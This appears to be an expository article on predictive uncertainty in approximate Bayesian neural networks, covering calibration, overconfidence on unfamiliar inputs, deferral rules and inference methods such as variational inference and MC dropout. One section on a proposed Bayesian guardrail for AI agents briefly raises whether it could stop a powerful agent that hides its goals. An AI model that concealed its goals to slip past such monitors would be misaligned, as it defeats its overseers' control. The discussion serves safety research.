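# Predictive uncertainty in approximate Bayesian neural networks: why it matters on unfamiliar inputs, and what benchmark regression tasks show about it

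## What a Bayesian neural network predicts

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, instead of one fixed value for each. This produces a distribution over outputs, which should be narrow on inputs that resemble the training data and wide on others. Nobody can compute the distribution over weights exactly for a network of useful size, so it has to be approximated, and the width of the output distribution depends a good deal on the approximation.

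### The single number of an ordinary network

Regression means predicting a continuous quantity, such as the price of a house from its floor area, age and location. An ordinary neural network for this task is a function f(x; w), where x is the input features and w is all the weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to bring the outputs close to the known prices, usually by reducing the average squared error. It ends with one setting of w, so the network predicts a single price for each new house.

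Suppose a standard neural network is trained to predict house prices from sales of houses with floor areas between 60 and 200 square metres. It will return a price for a house of 120 square metres and also for one of 900. Many similar sales constrain the price at 120, but the price at 900 depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data. A second training run from other random weights might fit the data equally well and give half that price. The network returns both prices as single numbers, with no indication that the second is less reliable. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, attribute the problem to standard training, which produces a point estimate of each weight, so the predictions don't account for how poorly the data may have determined it.

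The network can have a second output that predicts the variance of the noise, which helps where prices scatter. But the network learns this variance from the same houses, so at 900 square metres the predicted variance is as much an extrapolation as the predicted price.

### Prior, posterior and the predictive integral

A Bayesian treatment keeps every weight setting in play and gives each a probability. It begins with a prior p(w), the distribution over weights before any data. Hernández-Lobato and Adams use an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability of the training outcomes in the dataset D if w were the right setting. In their model each outcome is the network's output plus Gaussian noise, y = f(x; w) + ε, so the likelihood is a product of Gaussian densities, one per data point, and it falls quickly as outputs move away from outcomes.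 Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

Settings with high posterior probability fit the data and are not too improbable under the prior. The predictive distribution for a new input x averages over all of them:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Each setting w of the weights gives a distribution over y, here a Gaussian centred on f(x; w), and the integral mixes these distributions in proportion to the posterior probability of each w. The mixture is wider at inputs where the probable settings give more widely differing outputs.

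Neither this integral nor the normalising constant p(D), which is itself an integral over all weight settings, has a closed form when the network has nonlinear layers. Evaluating them on a grid of weight values is also infeasible. A network with 13 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and one output has 751 weights, counting the constant terms, so a grid with ten values per weight would have 10^751 points. The posterior also has a complicated shape. Swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function, so a good setting typically has 50! (about 3 × 10^64) equivalent copies in weight space.

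Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that the posterior over weights can stay spread out even with unlimited data, while the variance of the output shrinks to zero because all the remaining weight settings compute the same function. A wide distribution over weights is therefore not evidence that the predictions, which users act on, are uncertain.

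Researchers have used approximations from the start. In 1992, David MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. In 1995, Radford Neal used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that is still the closest available reference for the true posterior. Hernández-Lobato and Adams, who cite both, attribute the slow uptake of such methods to their failure to scale to large networks and datasets.

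Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, calls approximate inference "the only kind anybody does" but concludes that the classical arguments for Bayesian updating as the one rational way to reason apply only to exact inference. Those arguments imply that every approximation is irrational and give no reason to prefer one to another. Farquhar would instead judge an approximation by how well it performs in decision problems that test the behaviour we want from it, so the choice of test problem matters as much as the choice of method.

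### Noise and ignorance

The spread of a predictive distribution has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which function is right, and more data can reduce it. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, repeats the example of a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of her best estimate of 20% because she has little data. The 50% chance is aleatoric, and the doubt about the 20% is epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring another feature can reduce it. For example, two houses of the same size and age may sell for very different prices, and adding the street as an input can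 explain some of the difference.

In regression the usual way to separate the two is the law of total variance, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman note in *Position* (2025):

Var(y|x,D) = E_w[Var(y|x,w)] + Var_w(E[y|x,w])

Here E_w and Var_w are the mean and variance over the posterior. The average noise variance, E_w[Var(y|x,w)], is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the mean predictions, Var_w(E[y|x,w]), is the epistemic part.

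Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely weight samples and the noise variance is 1. At an unfamiliar input, the samples predict 2, 4 and 6. Their mean is 4 and the squared deviations are 4, 0 and 4, so the epistemic variance is 8/3, or 2.67, and the total variance is 3.67. Near the training data, the same samples predict 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. The mean is still 4, but the epistemic variance is 0.02/3, less than 0.01, so nearly all of the total variance of 1.01 is noise. If both mixtures are approximated as Gaussians, the 90% interval is 0.85 to 7.15 at the unfamiliar input and 2.35 to 5.65 near the data. An ordinary network with the middle set of weights and the correct noise variance would predict 4 in both places, with almost the same interval as the narrower one.

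### Calibration and kinds of unfamiliar input

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Over many predictions, for example, its 90% intervals should contain 90% of the outcomes. This coverage is an average over the test inputs, so it can hide poor calibration on a small group of them. If one test input in a hundred is unfamiliar, and the intervals contain 90.8% of the outcomes on familiar inputs but only 10% on unfamiliar ones, overall coverage is still 90%.

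An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training inputs. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation of input to output stays the same, as when a model fitted to small houses is used to predict the prices of large ones in the same market. If all prices rise by a fifth over a year while the houses stay the same, the relation has changed. A BNN's predictive spread cannot reveal this change from the inputs, because it depends only on the input x and the training data.

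Some unfamiliar inputs fall between clusters of training data, as when the new house is medium-sized but the sales records contain only small flats and large villas. Others fall far outside all the clusters, like the 900-square-metre house. Others are a different kind of thing, like a warehouse entered into the house-price model or a holiday photograph sent to a chest X-ray classifier.

Even an exact posterior's spread in a gap between data points depends on which functions the model allows. For a straight line fitted to ten points at x = −1 and ten at x = 1, with noise variance 1 and a flat prior over slope and intercept, the epistemic variance at x is 1/20 + x²/20. This is 0.10 at the clusters, 1.30 far outside them at x = 5, and 0.05 at x = 0, so the variance is lowest in the middle of the gap, where there are no data. That is correct if the true function is a straight line. But a neural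 network can also fit functions that bend between the clusters, and its posterior should include functions that bend there in different ways. Good uncertainty estimates far outside the data therefore do not imply good estimates in gaps.

There is no comparable calculation for the warehouse. Its floor area and age may be well within the range of the houses. If so, x resembles the input for a house and omits whatever makes the warehouse different. The spread can then be small even though the prediction is badly wrong.

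### Whether the split is well defined

Researchers have heavily criticized the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic in recent years, partly over what the terms mean and partly over whether the two can be measured separately. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that "epistemic uncertainty" has been used for three different quantities: the entropy of the weights (how spread out their distribution is), the information that an outcome would give about the weights, and the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring. Even in very simple models with exact inference, the information measure was a poor estimate of this fall in entropy when there was little data. They instead define uncertainty as the loss one expects, under one's own beliefs, from the best available action in a given decision. This equals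 the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. The reducible part is whatever further data from a specified source would remove. They add that a model's own uncertainty cannot settle whether to trust the model, which requires a comparison with something outside it.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all training inputs are x = 0 and their labels are fair coin flips, while the label at x = 1 equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the training labels. The uncertainty at x = 1 is one full bit, and by the usual information measure all of it is epistemic. No number of further samples at x = 0 reduces it, but one observation at x = 1 removes it entirely. The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as what more data removes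 therefore contradicts the textbook measure unless it specifies which data. Young also notes that a predictor in this state passes every calibration check.

In a noisier version of the construction, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Young trained groups of eight networks from different random starts, and the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training. The setting is artificial because data at x = 0 give no information about x = 1, whereas real features usually carry some information across a gap. It still fairly represents the worst case for an unfamiliar input.

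The broadest evidence on measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately comes from image classification, where researchers split entropy rather than variance. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions gave aleatoric and epistemic estimates with a rank correlation of at least 0.78. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. Pairing a dedicated out-of-distribution (OOD) detector with an ordinary network reduced the correlation to 0.15. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also reports that, of two separately built estimates, one tracked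 the model's errors and the other tracked ambiguity in the input. The failure to separate the two uncertainties therefore seems to come from computing both estimates from the same set of predictions.

Defenders of the split have responded mostly with theoretical arguments. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a variance-based split because it avoids several formal objections to the entropy version, such as that the epistemic term is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive both terms from a single expected loss and attribute the competing measures to different loss functions. Their derivation also produces a bias term, the distance between the average prediction and the truth, which nobody can compute from the model alone.

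In regression, the dispute is about bias. Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and runs smoothly with much more noise on the right. An ensemble of networks smoothed over the oscillations. The resulting error made its aleatoric estimate far too high on the left, while its epistemic estimate stayed low there. Alamri and colleagues accept such findings but do not think they reveal a defect, because disagreement among models measures variance and cannot detect an error the models share. They also describe a benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues (2026) that keeps the real inputs of standard regression datasets but simulates the outcomes, so that the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are known. The uncertainty estimates tested on it followed the variance and responded only weakly to bias.

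## Why uncertainty matters when a model is deployed

A deployed system can pass a case to a person or hand control to a simpler and safer fallback instead of acting on a prediction. Both options have drawbacks, so a predictive distribution is useful in deployment if it shows when one of them is still better than acting on the prediction.

### The deferral rule

Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction causes a loss L and deferring causes a loss c. If the chance of error is p, the average loss from acting is pL, so the system should act when pL < c, or p < c/L. If the loss is 100 for an error and 5 for deferring, the system should act only when the chance of error is below 5%.

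In practice nobody knows p, so the system has to use the model's estimate. If the model gives 1% where the true chance of error is 20%, the system acts at an average cost of 20 when a referral would have cost 5, so it loses 15 per case. If the model gives 20% where the truth is 1%, the system refers the case at a cost of 5 when acting would have cost 1 on average, so it loses only 4. A needless referral never loses more than 5, while acting when it should have referred can lose up to 95. An estimate of 1% where the truth is 4% loses nothing, because both are below the 5% threshold for referral.

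In regression, someone first has to decide how large a miss counts as an error. In the earlier example with three weight samples, the total variance is 3.67 at the unfamiliar input and 1.01 near the data. If a miss of more than 3 counts as an error, the Gaussian approximation gives a chance of error of about 12% at the unfamiliar input and 0.3% near the data, so following the rule means referring the first case and acting on the second. An ordinary network with a noise variance of 1 gives 0.3% for both, so following the rule means acting on both.

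### Why average calibration is not enough

Consider a model that predicts a 1% chance of error on each of 10,000 cases. Of these, 9,900 are familiar and produce 80 errors, and 100 are unfamiliar and produce 20. The 100 errors match the predicted 1%, so the model passes a calibration check. The system acts on every case, for a total loss of 10,000.

A second model passes the same check but gives a 20% chance of error on the unfamiliar cases and 0.8% on the others. The system now refers the 100 unfamiliar cases, which costs 500. The 80 remaining errors cost 8,000, for a total of 8,500. The saving of 1,500 comes entirely from referring the unfamiliar cases, which are 1% of all cases.

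The gap widens if unfamiliar cases become more common after deployment. If they make up a tenth of the cases, the first model produces about 273 errors per 10,000 while still predicting 100. A calibration check on held-out data with the original mix does not detect this, and if the held-out data contain no unfamiliar cases, the check does not measure calibration on them.

### Overconfidence far from the data

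Ordinary classifiers can fail badly on such cases. A classifier network computes a score f_k(x) for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence, and one minus the confidence is the obvious estimate of p for the deferral rule. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this estimate generally goes to zero far from the data if the network uses ReLUs, very common units that output max(0, t) for an input t.

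Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the network is linear, up to a constant, within each of a finite number of regions of the input space. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it, and since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows in the input αx. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 1.

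For example, if the scores of two classes differ by 0.2α, the confidence is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. It passes the 95% needed for acting at about α = 15, even if nothing in the data supports the prediction at that distance.

The theorem holds in almost every direction, provided that no region gives two classes identical linear parts. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. Temperature scaling, a common fix that divides all scores by a constant, only shifts the problem to larger values of α. With a constant of 10, the example still reaches 99.995% confidence at α = 500. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

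Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying noise images by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values have a fixed range, and the theorem does not directly cover inputs limited to such a range. But the classifiers were also overconfident on valid images. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles averaged 95% confidence on its own test images and 80% on house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

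A distribution over the weights changes the limit. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse classifiers with two classes and a Gaussian over the weights. Far from the data, the standard deviation of the score gap grows in proportion to α, just as the gap does. They approximate the averaged confidence by σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and

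z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

for a gap with mean m and variance v. As α grows, z approaches a constant, so the confidence stays below 1. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough for this.

The constant still depends on how wide the Gaussian is. In the example with m = 0.2α, the system defers when the standard deviation is 0.2α, which gives a limiting confidence of 83%, but acts when it is 0.02α, which gives more than 99.9999%. The limit falls below 95% only if the standard deviation exceeds about 0.11α. So the theorem rules out the worst behaviour but doesn't ensure that the system defers when it should. Kristiadi and colleagues also show that, for the Laplace approximation, a wider prior lowers confidence near the training data as well as far away, and the lower confidence near the data leads to more needless referrals under the deferral rule.

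### Distributional shift as a safety problem

The safety literature raised the problem before these proofs. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) include robustness to distributional change among five research problems about accidents. They want a model that often performs well on a new distribution and whose failures there can be detected, so that the system can act conservatively or ask a person. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy speech. They also imagine a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for inspection, which is the mistake that loses 15 in the example above. They worry too that safety checks often rely on learned models. For example, a vision system that judges whether a route is clear may fail silently when its inputs differ enough from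 its training data.

One statistical remedy is to weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of the input's density after deployment to its density in training, and use the weighted examples to estimate the error on the new distribution. If large houses make up one training sale in a thousand but half of the cases after deployment, each sale of a large house counts 500 times, and the estimate depends on a handful of sales. Sizes absent from the training data have no examples to reweight. The method also assumes covariate shift, an assumption that Amodei and colleagues consider especially risky for safety because nobody can test it without outcomes from the new distribution.

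If a model family contains the true function, the training data needs no reweighting, because that function is the best predictor on both the training and deployment distributions. The Bayesian approach also relies on the family containing the true function. Amodei and colleagues warn that real model families are often misspecified and that researchers did not yet fully understand how to maintain uncertainty on novel inputs. Research on distribution shift and research on AI safety have since become more closely connected. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems, on the grounds that methods for one can often be used for the other.

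### Passing uncertainty through a pipeline

Many systems run several models in sequence and make a decision only at the end. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car with a perception layer that identifies objects, a prediction layer that predicts their movements and a decision layer that steers and brakes. The paper cites a fatal crash in which the perception component misclassified the white side of a trailer as bright sky, and the motion planner used that incorrect result.

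In their main example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the vehicle's path, and the perception layer misses the car's flashing indicator. Suppose the perception layer gives a 30% probability that the indicator is on, and the car turns with probability 90% if it is on and 2% if it is off. If the perception layer passes on only its best guess, "off", the prediction layer computes a 2% chance of a turn. If it passes on the probability, the result is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28%. If the vehicle brakes when the chance of a turn is above 5%, it proceeds in the first case and brakes in the second, although the perception layer's best guess is the same in both.

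This argument rests on a hypothetical case, and McAllister and colleagues acknowledge what the approach would require in practice. Each layer would have to accept probability distributions as inputs, which research on scene prediction had hardly explored, and process them fast enough for driving. Approximate inference can also understate the variance, and errors from successive approximations may accumulate along the pipeline. If the perception layer had given the indicator a probability of 1% instead of 30%, the estimated chance of a turn would have been below 3% and the car would have driven on. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because the predicted positions of other road users three to ten seconds ahead may cover the whole road, and a car that only minimised the chance of collision would then never move.

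### Bayesian guardrails for AI agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which plan and act on their own. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probabilities of answers to questions and has no goals. One of its uses would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes. If that probability exceeded a threshold, the guardrail would block the action, whereas the deferral rule would refer it.

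One argument for a Bayesian guardrail is that ordinary training can settle on one of several equally good explanations of the data. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 90% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has 10% and gives it a 60% chance. The weighted average is about 6.1%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks the action. A guardrail that used only the more probable theory would allow it. The same calculation applies to rival readings of an ambiguous safety instruction.

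Bengio and colleagues propose a single network that generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability. They contrast this with past work on BNNs, which learn distributions over network weights. Results about BNNs are therefore relevant to the proposal only indirectly, in that both approaches face the difficulty of approximating a posterior.

For an exact posterior there are mathematical guarantees, though demanding ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory i* never falls below δ times its prior probability P(i*). The true probability of harm is then at most

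sup_i P(i|D) P(harm|i) / (δ P(i*))

where the supremum, in effect the largest value, runs over all theories i. If δ is 0.05 and the true theory has a prior of 1%, the divisor is 0.0005. To guarantee a true chance of harm below 5%, the product of posterior and harm probability would have to stay below 0.0025% for every theory. A theory with a posterior of 1% that predicts a 1% chance of harm already exceeds this fourfold. The bound also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, and nobody knows its prior probability.

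Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several further weaknesses of an approximate posterior. The network may never find some good theories, and if it misses the one that predicts harm, the averaged probability of harm will be too low. Researchers have so far tried the inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains. To allow for approximation errors, Bengio and colleagues suggest putting an interval around each harm probability and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. They leave open whether the guardrail would work against a powerful agent that hides its goals. Farquhar's objection that the classical arguments for Bayesian updating cover only exact inference also applies here.

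### Conformal prediction and separate detectors

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage and needs no posterior. Suppose an ordinary network predicts the prices of 99 held-out houses, and we sort its absolute errors from smallest to largest. The interval for a new house is the prediction plus or minus the 90th error. If the new house is exchangeable with the others, meaning that any ordering of the 100 houses is equally probable, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The interval then has at least a 90% chance of containing the price, even if the network predicts poorly.

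This is a stronger guarantee than an approximate BNN has on familiar inputs, and it takes little computation. But a 900-square-metre house is not exchangeable with houses of 60 to 200 square metres, and the simple version gives it an interval of the same width as any other house. Dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation makes the interval wider where that standard deviation is larger. The width at 900 square metres then depends on the model's prediction there, so the original problem returns. The 90% is also only an average over houses, which is the same weakness ordinary calibration has. Bengio and colleagues cite a tutorial on conformal prediction as a source of methods for the intervals around their harm probabilities. Intervals made with those methods would also depend on exchangeability.

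A separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a more direct alternative. It scores how unusual an input is, and the system defers when the score is high. This can be easier than prediction. Amodei and colleagues point out that a test distribution may differ so much from the training distribution that accurate predictions are hopeless, while an estimate of the error only needs to be large.

In a related approach, Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to raise the confidence as far as possible. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, this lowered mean confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. But mean confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from a hundred other classes, which look more like the training images. Even after this training, scaling noise images up far enough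 produced 99.9% confidence.

The drawback of a detector is that its score isn't a probability of error. A house of 205 square metres is outside the training range, but its price may be easy to predict from houses of 190 square metres. If so, a detector that refers it wastes 5. A good predictive distribution would account for both the house's distance from the training data and how much the plausible functions disagree about its price. It has this advantage only if it is accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Otherwise, an ordinary network with a detector may well be the better choice, as the results of Mucsányi and colleagues for such a pairing also suggest.

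### What happens after a warning

The rule so far assumes that a referral always leads to the right answer. If the specialist is wrong on 10% of referred cases, those errors add an average of 10 to the referral cost of 5. Referring cases that the model gets wrong 20% of the time then saves 5 per case instead of 15, and referral is worthwhile only when the model's chance of error is above 15%, rather than 5%. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) simulates the referral of uncertain retinal scans and finds better accuracy on the scans that the model keeps, but the simulation doesn't include specialists' decisions on the referred scans.

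Whether a specialist can do better than the model depends partly on the source of the uncertainty. If the spread is mostly noise, a valuer can help only by learning something the model was not given, for instance by visiting the house. If the spread is epistemic, a valuer who has handled many houses of that size may do better with only the original features. The total spread alone doesn't show which kind of help is needed.

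Users may also ignore warnings. If a specialist would correct every flagged error but users overlook half the warnings, the average saving falls from 15 to 7.5 per flagged case. Even accurate warnings can seem unreliable. When the chance of error is 10%, nine out of ten flagged predictions are right, so users may stop paying attention even though each referral still saves 5 on average. Showing users the costs alongside the probability could help them see why a prediction that is usually right is still worth checking.

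Sometimes there is too little time for a person to respond to a model's uncertainty. McAllister and colleagues mention an alarm that tells the passenger to take control, but they also give a typical sensor range of about 100 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second. The passenger would have 3.3 seconds to notice the alarm, understand the situation and steer away from an obstacle at the edge of that range. The fallback then has to be automatic, such as slowing down while the uncertainty is high. This means no user has to interpret a warning, but also that nobody can correct the system's response if the predicted spread is too narrow.

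## How approximate inference produces the spread

Approximate inference methods differ in how much of the posterior they keep, and the parts they drop cannot contribute to the predictive spread. The differences are easiest to see on the small network described earlier, which has 50 hidden units and 751 weights. Hernández-Lobato and Adams trained a network of this size on the Boston Housing data, which contains 506 records of house prices with 13 features each. Ordinary training produces a maximum a posteriori (MAP) network, which uses only the most probable setting of the weights.

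A model with two weights is small enough to check by hand, unlike one with 751. Let the predicted price be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the floor area and x₂ the number of rooms, both rescaled to average zero. Ten houses have sold, and for each one x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or both −1, because larger houses have more rooms. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1, the sales determine w₁ + w₂ fairly well but give no information about w₁ − w₂. The exact epistemic variance is 0.095 for another large house with many rooms (x₁ = x₂ = 1) and 2 for a large house with few rooms (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1). A good approximation should reproduce both variances.

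### Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of the others, so it stores 751 means and 751 standard deviations. Training adjusts these 1,502 numbers to bring their joint distribution, q(w), close to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)]

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence from the posterior contains the intractable p(D), but it also satisfies

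log p(D) = L(q) + KL(q(w)‖p(w|D))

with

L(q) = Σ_n E_q[log p(y_n|x_n,w)] − KL(q(w)‖p(w))

L(q) is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the bound lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The sum in L(q) measures how well weights drawn from q fit the data, and the KL term penalises q for differing from the prior.

Each training step draws a standard normal number ε_i for every weight, sets w_i = m_i + s_i ε_i, and computes the fit on a batch of data. Backpropagation then computes how to change the mean m_i and the standard deviation s_i to raise the bound. To predict, one draws perhaps 100 settings of the weights, runs the network once with each, and averages the resulting Gaussians.

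MFVI discards all correlation between weights. In the house example, the best independent Gaussians each have a variance of 1/11, the variance one weight would have if the other were fixed. The epistemic variance is then 0.18 for both houses, which is about twice the correct value for the familiar house and an eleventh of the correct value for the unfamiliar one. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) describe the same effect in networks in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. A distribution can be tight at the data and wide elsewhere only if changes in some weights compensate for changes in others. They also prove, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, that independent output weights cannot make the variance rise between two regions where it is low.

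Keeping the correlations would require another 281,625 numbers for this network, one for each pair of weights. Foong and colleagues tried this and found that training was slow and the results on standard datasets were poor, probably because the bound was hard to optimise.

Farquhar argues that independence between weights matters less in deeper networks. Their output depends on products of weight matrices, and the entries of a product can be correlated even if the entries of each matrix are independent. With three layers of weights, all sufficiently wide, independent weights can produce practically any predictive distribution. The argument does not apply to the 50-unit network, which has only two layers of weights. Even in deeper networks, training may not find a suitable weight distribution.

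If all 751 weights have standard deviation s, nearly every draw is about 27s from the mean, since √751 ≈ 27.4. Farquhar attributes part of the difficulty of training large networks by MFVI to this scatter, which makes the estimated gradients noisy. Training is also harder because each good setting has many equivalent copies, and a single Gaussian cannot cover separate copies. According to Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich (2024), in *BALI*, the bound then favours solutions in which the copies overlap, such as a return to the prior. Such a solution fits the data badly.

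### Probabilistic backpropagation

Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), the method that Hernández-Lobato and Adams introduced, also stores a mean and a variance for each weight, but it uses no random draws. It computes how the uncertainty in the weights spreads through the network. Consider a weighted sum Σ w_i z_i, where each weight has mean m_i and variance v_i, and each incoming value has mean μ_i and variance r_i. If all of them are independent, the sum has

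mean = Σ m_i μ_i

variance = Σ (m_i² r_i + v_i μ_i² + v_i r_i)

In the first layer, the incoming values are the known features of the house, so r_i = 0. PBP treats each sum as Gaussian, calculates the mean and variance after the ReLU, and treats that result as Gaussian too. The output layer gives a mean and variance for the price. PBP adds the noise variance to this variance, and Z is the density of the observed price under the resulting Gaussian.

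A backward pass then gives the derivatives of log Z, the log evidence for this one house, and PBP updates every weight:

m_new = m + v ∂log Z/∂m

v_new = v − v² [(∂log Z/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Z/∂v]

The variance v acts as a learning rate, so uncertain weights change more. If Z were exact, the updated Gaussian would have the same mean and variance as the exact posterior for that weight after updating on one more house. PBP then drops the correlations between weights that the house introduced and moves to the next house.

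In the two-weight model, a single pass through the ten sales gives an epistemic variance of 0.23 for both houses. The sales provide no information about w₁ − w₂, but each sale reduces the variance of both weights. Because the approximation ignores correlations between the weights, the variance of w₁ − w₂ falls too.

Further passes over the data make this worse. Hernández-Lobato and Adams warn that too many passes can lead PBP to underestimate the variances, because it treats each repeated data point as a new one. They used 40 passes in their experiments. After 40 passes in the two-weight model, the epistemic variance is 0.005 for both houses, as if 400 houses had sold. Expectation propagation avoids this repeated counting by removing a data point's old contribution before adding the new one. It has to store a contribution for every data point, and Hernández-Lobato and Adams rejected it because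 of the memory needed for large datasets. For 455 training records and 751 weights, it would store about 680,000 numbers, which a modern computer can easily hold.

The variances are still useful despite the overcounting. When Hernández-Lobato and Adams added training points one at a time, choosing the point with the highest predictive variance gave lower errors than choosing at random on several datasets. This method only needs PBP to rank the points correctly, so the result is weaker evidence about the size of the variances.

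PBP requires little computation. Training took 13 seconds on the Boston data, compared with 677 seconds for ordinary backpropagation, which needed 30 reruns to choose its settings. PBP makes each prediction in a single pass through the network, using means and variances.

### MC dropout

Dropout is a common technique against overfitting that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Normally the user switches it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. In their method, MC dropout, one runs the network T times on the same input, each time with a different random set of units at zero. The mean of the T outputs is the prediction, and the predictive variance is

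Var(y|x) ≈ 1/τ + (sample variance of the T outputs)

The precision τ is the inverse of the noise variance. Gal and Ghahramani obtain it from

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, N is the number of training points, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and l is a length-scale that sets the width of the prior. With p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 455 and λ = 0.0001, τ is about 9.9 and the noise variance about 0.10. Doubling λ would double the noise variance, so a penalty chosen only for accuracy also changes the intervals unless l changes with it.

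The method stores only the 751 trained weights, takes one training run and works on any network already trained with dropout. Dropping different combinations of inputs and hidden units gives 2^63 possible networks, all sharing these weights.

Suppose both trained weights in the house example equal 1 and dropout keeps each input with probability 0.9. The variance of the output is then 0.9 × 0.1 × (1² + 1²) = 0.18 for both houses. It would still be 0.18 after ten thousand sales if the trained weights and the dropout rate did not change, although the exact variance for the familiar house would be close to zero.

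### Whether dropout is Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani derive MC dropout from variational inference. They take q(w) to be the distribution over weights that random dropping produces. After some approximations, the variational objective becomes the one that dropout training already minimises, the usual training error plus a penalty on large weights. On this reading, training a network with dropout is approximate inference in a Bayesian model, the deep Gaussian process.

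Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a flaw in this derivation. Random dropping puts all its probability on weight settings that have probability zero under the true posterior, which is continuous. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore undefined, and so is the bound. Gal and Ghahramani had worked around the problem by adding a little noise or by making the weights discrete. Hron and colleagues proved that these workarounds lead, in the limit, to a different objective, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. This gives the training procedure a justification, but not as ordinary variational inference.

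Hron and colleagues are more critical of Gaussian dropout, which multiplies values by Gaussian noise and uses a prior density proportional to 1/|w| for each weight w. This prior has infinite mass near zero, and the resulting posterior generally cannot be normalised, in which case there is no posterior to approximate. They reinterpret the method as maximum likelihood with a penalty, which may still predict well.

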